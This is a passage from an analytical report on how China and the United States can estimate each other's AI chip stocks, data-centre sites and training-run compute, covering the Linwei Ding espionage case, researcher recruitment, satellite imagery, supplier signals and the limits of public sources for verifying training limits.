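CAICT's earlier comparisons are even less useful for counting AI chips. Its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* compared China's total computing power with other countries', but the 135 EFLOPS it reported for China included general-purpose servers.

### Theft, recruitment and suppliers

The best-established case of AI espionage involving China concerns the design of computing systems. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly working with Chinese technology companies, Ding had copied more than 1,000 confidential files describing Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one computer.

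Such files could help a Chinese company build a better cluster. The charges did not concern how many chips Google had or how much compute it used for a particular model, and the verdict doesn't establish that the Chinese government received the files.

Chinese companies can also learn about American methods by hiring researchers who have worked or trained in the United States. In 2025, ByteDance recruited a senior researcher from Google and Tencent recruited one from OpenAI. 彭 advises Chinese companies to open research centres in the United States or buy start-ups there to hire researchers trained in the country. People who have worked on a training run may remember roughly how large it was. But changing jobs is legal, and these hires are not evidence that anyone passed on confidential figures.

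China has its own satellites that can photograph American data centres. The SuperView Neo-1 satellites, which a Chinese state-owned company has operated since 2022, take images with pixels about 30 centimetres wide, sharp enough to count cooling units. Chinese intelligence agencies probably photograph the largest American sites, but they would learn little about the chips inside that they couldn't get from commercial images and company announcements.

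Chinese suppliers may know more about future sites. Zhongji Innolight, for example, sells American technology companies the optical modules that carry data between chips. A jump in orders could reveal an expansion months before the data centre opens. But the number of modules per chip depends on the network's design, so orders only roughly indicate how many chips will be installed. It is not publicly known whether the Chinese government collects this information from suppliers.

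### Which side sees more

China can estimate American chip stocks more accurately than outsiders can estimate Chinese ones. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the chips Google owns runs from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100 equivalents, so the top is about 1.4 times the bottom. For ChinaTalk's count of chips in China, the top is 2.6 times the bottom, though that interval is probably too wide. American companies also have no need to smuggle Nvidia chips, so estimates of their stocks avoid one of the largest uncertainties in the Chinese total.

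Beijing may even find it easier to count the compute of some American companies than that of its own. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025) says that Chinese governments have long lacked a clear figure for their computing resources because their statistics couldn't keep up with the growth.

China can also see US sites more clearly than the US can see Chinese ones, because American sites are better documented. It is less clear who uses them, since SpaceX, for instance, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

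Outsiders can see individual training runs much more clearly in China than in the US. DeepSeek disclosed enough about V4-Pro for anyone to calculate its pre-training compute, and the weights even offer clues about which chips may have been used. The two rough calculations above for OpenAI's largest run differ by a factor of 14. Chinese developers could misstate their token counts, but an error that large is implausible.

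| What the analyst wants to know | Better view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | China's view of the US | Large owners publish accounts |
| Sites | China's view of the US | Permits, announcements and a public database |
| Training runs | Outsiders' view of China | Developers publish weights and often token counts |

One objection to this ranking for compute stocks is that it compares percentage errors. In absolute terms, far more compute could go unnoticed in the United States. Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind alone is 1.5 million H100e wide, almost as much as ChinaTalk counts in all of China. Estimates of OpenAI's fleet are uncertain enough that an extra 100,000 H100e there could go unnoticed, which is five times DeepSeek's total reported compute in the spring of 2026.

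Percentages are good enough for judging which country has more compute. They are much less adequate for checking compliance with a limit on training, because 100,000 H100e could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, more than ten times the estimate for Kimi K3. A Chinese inspector relying on public sources could know the address of every large American data centre and still miss a run of that size.

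Secret sources could also overturn the ranking for training runs. Many employees at an American lab know facts that no public analyst does, and one informant could tell Beijing the size of an unreleased model. Ding copied files for about a year while working at Google, so such access is possible. No public case shows that China has obtained the parameters, token count or GPU-hours of a leading American model this way.
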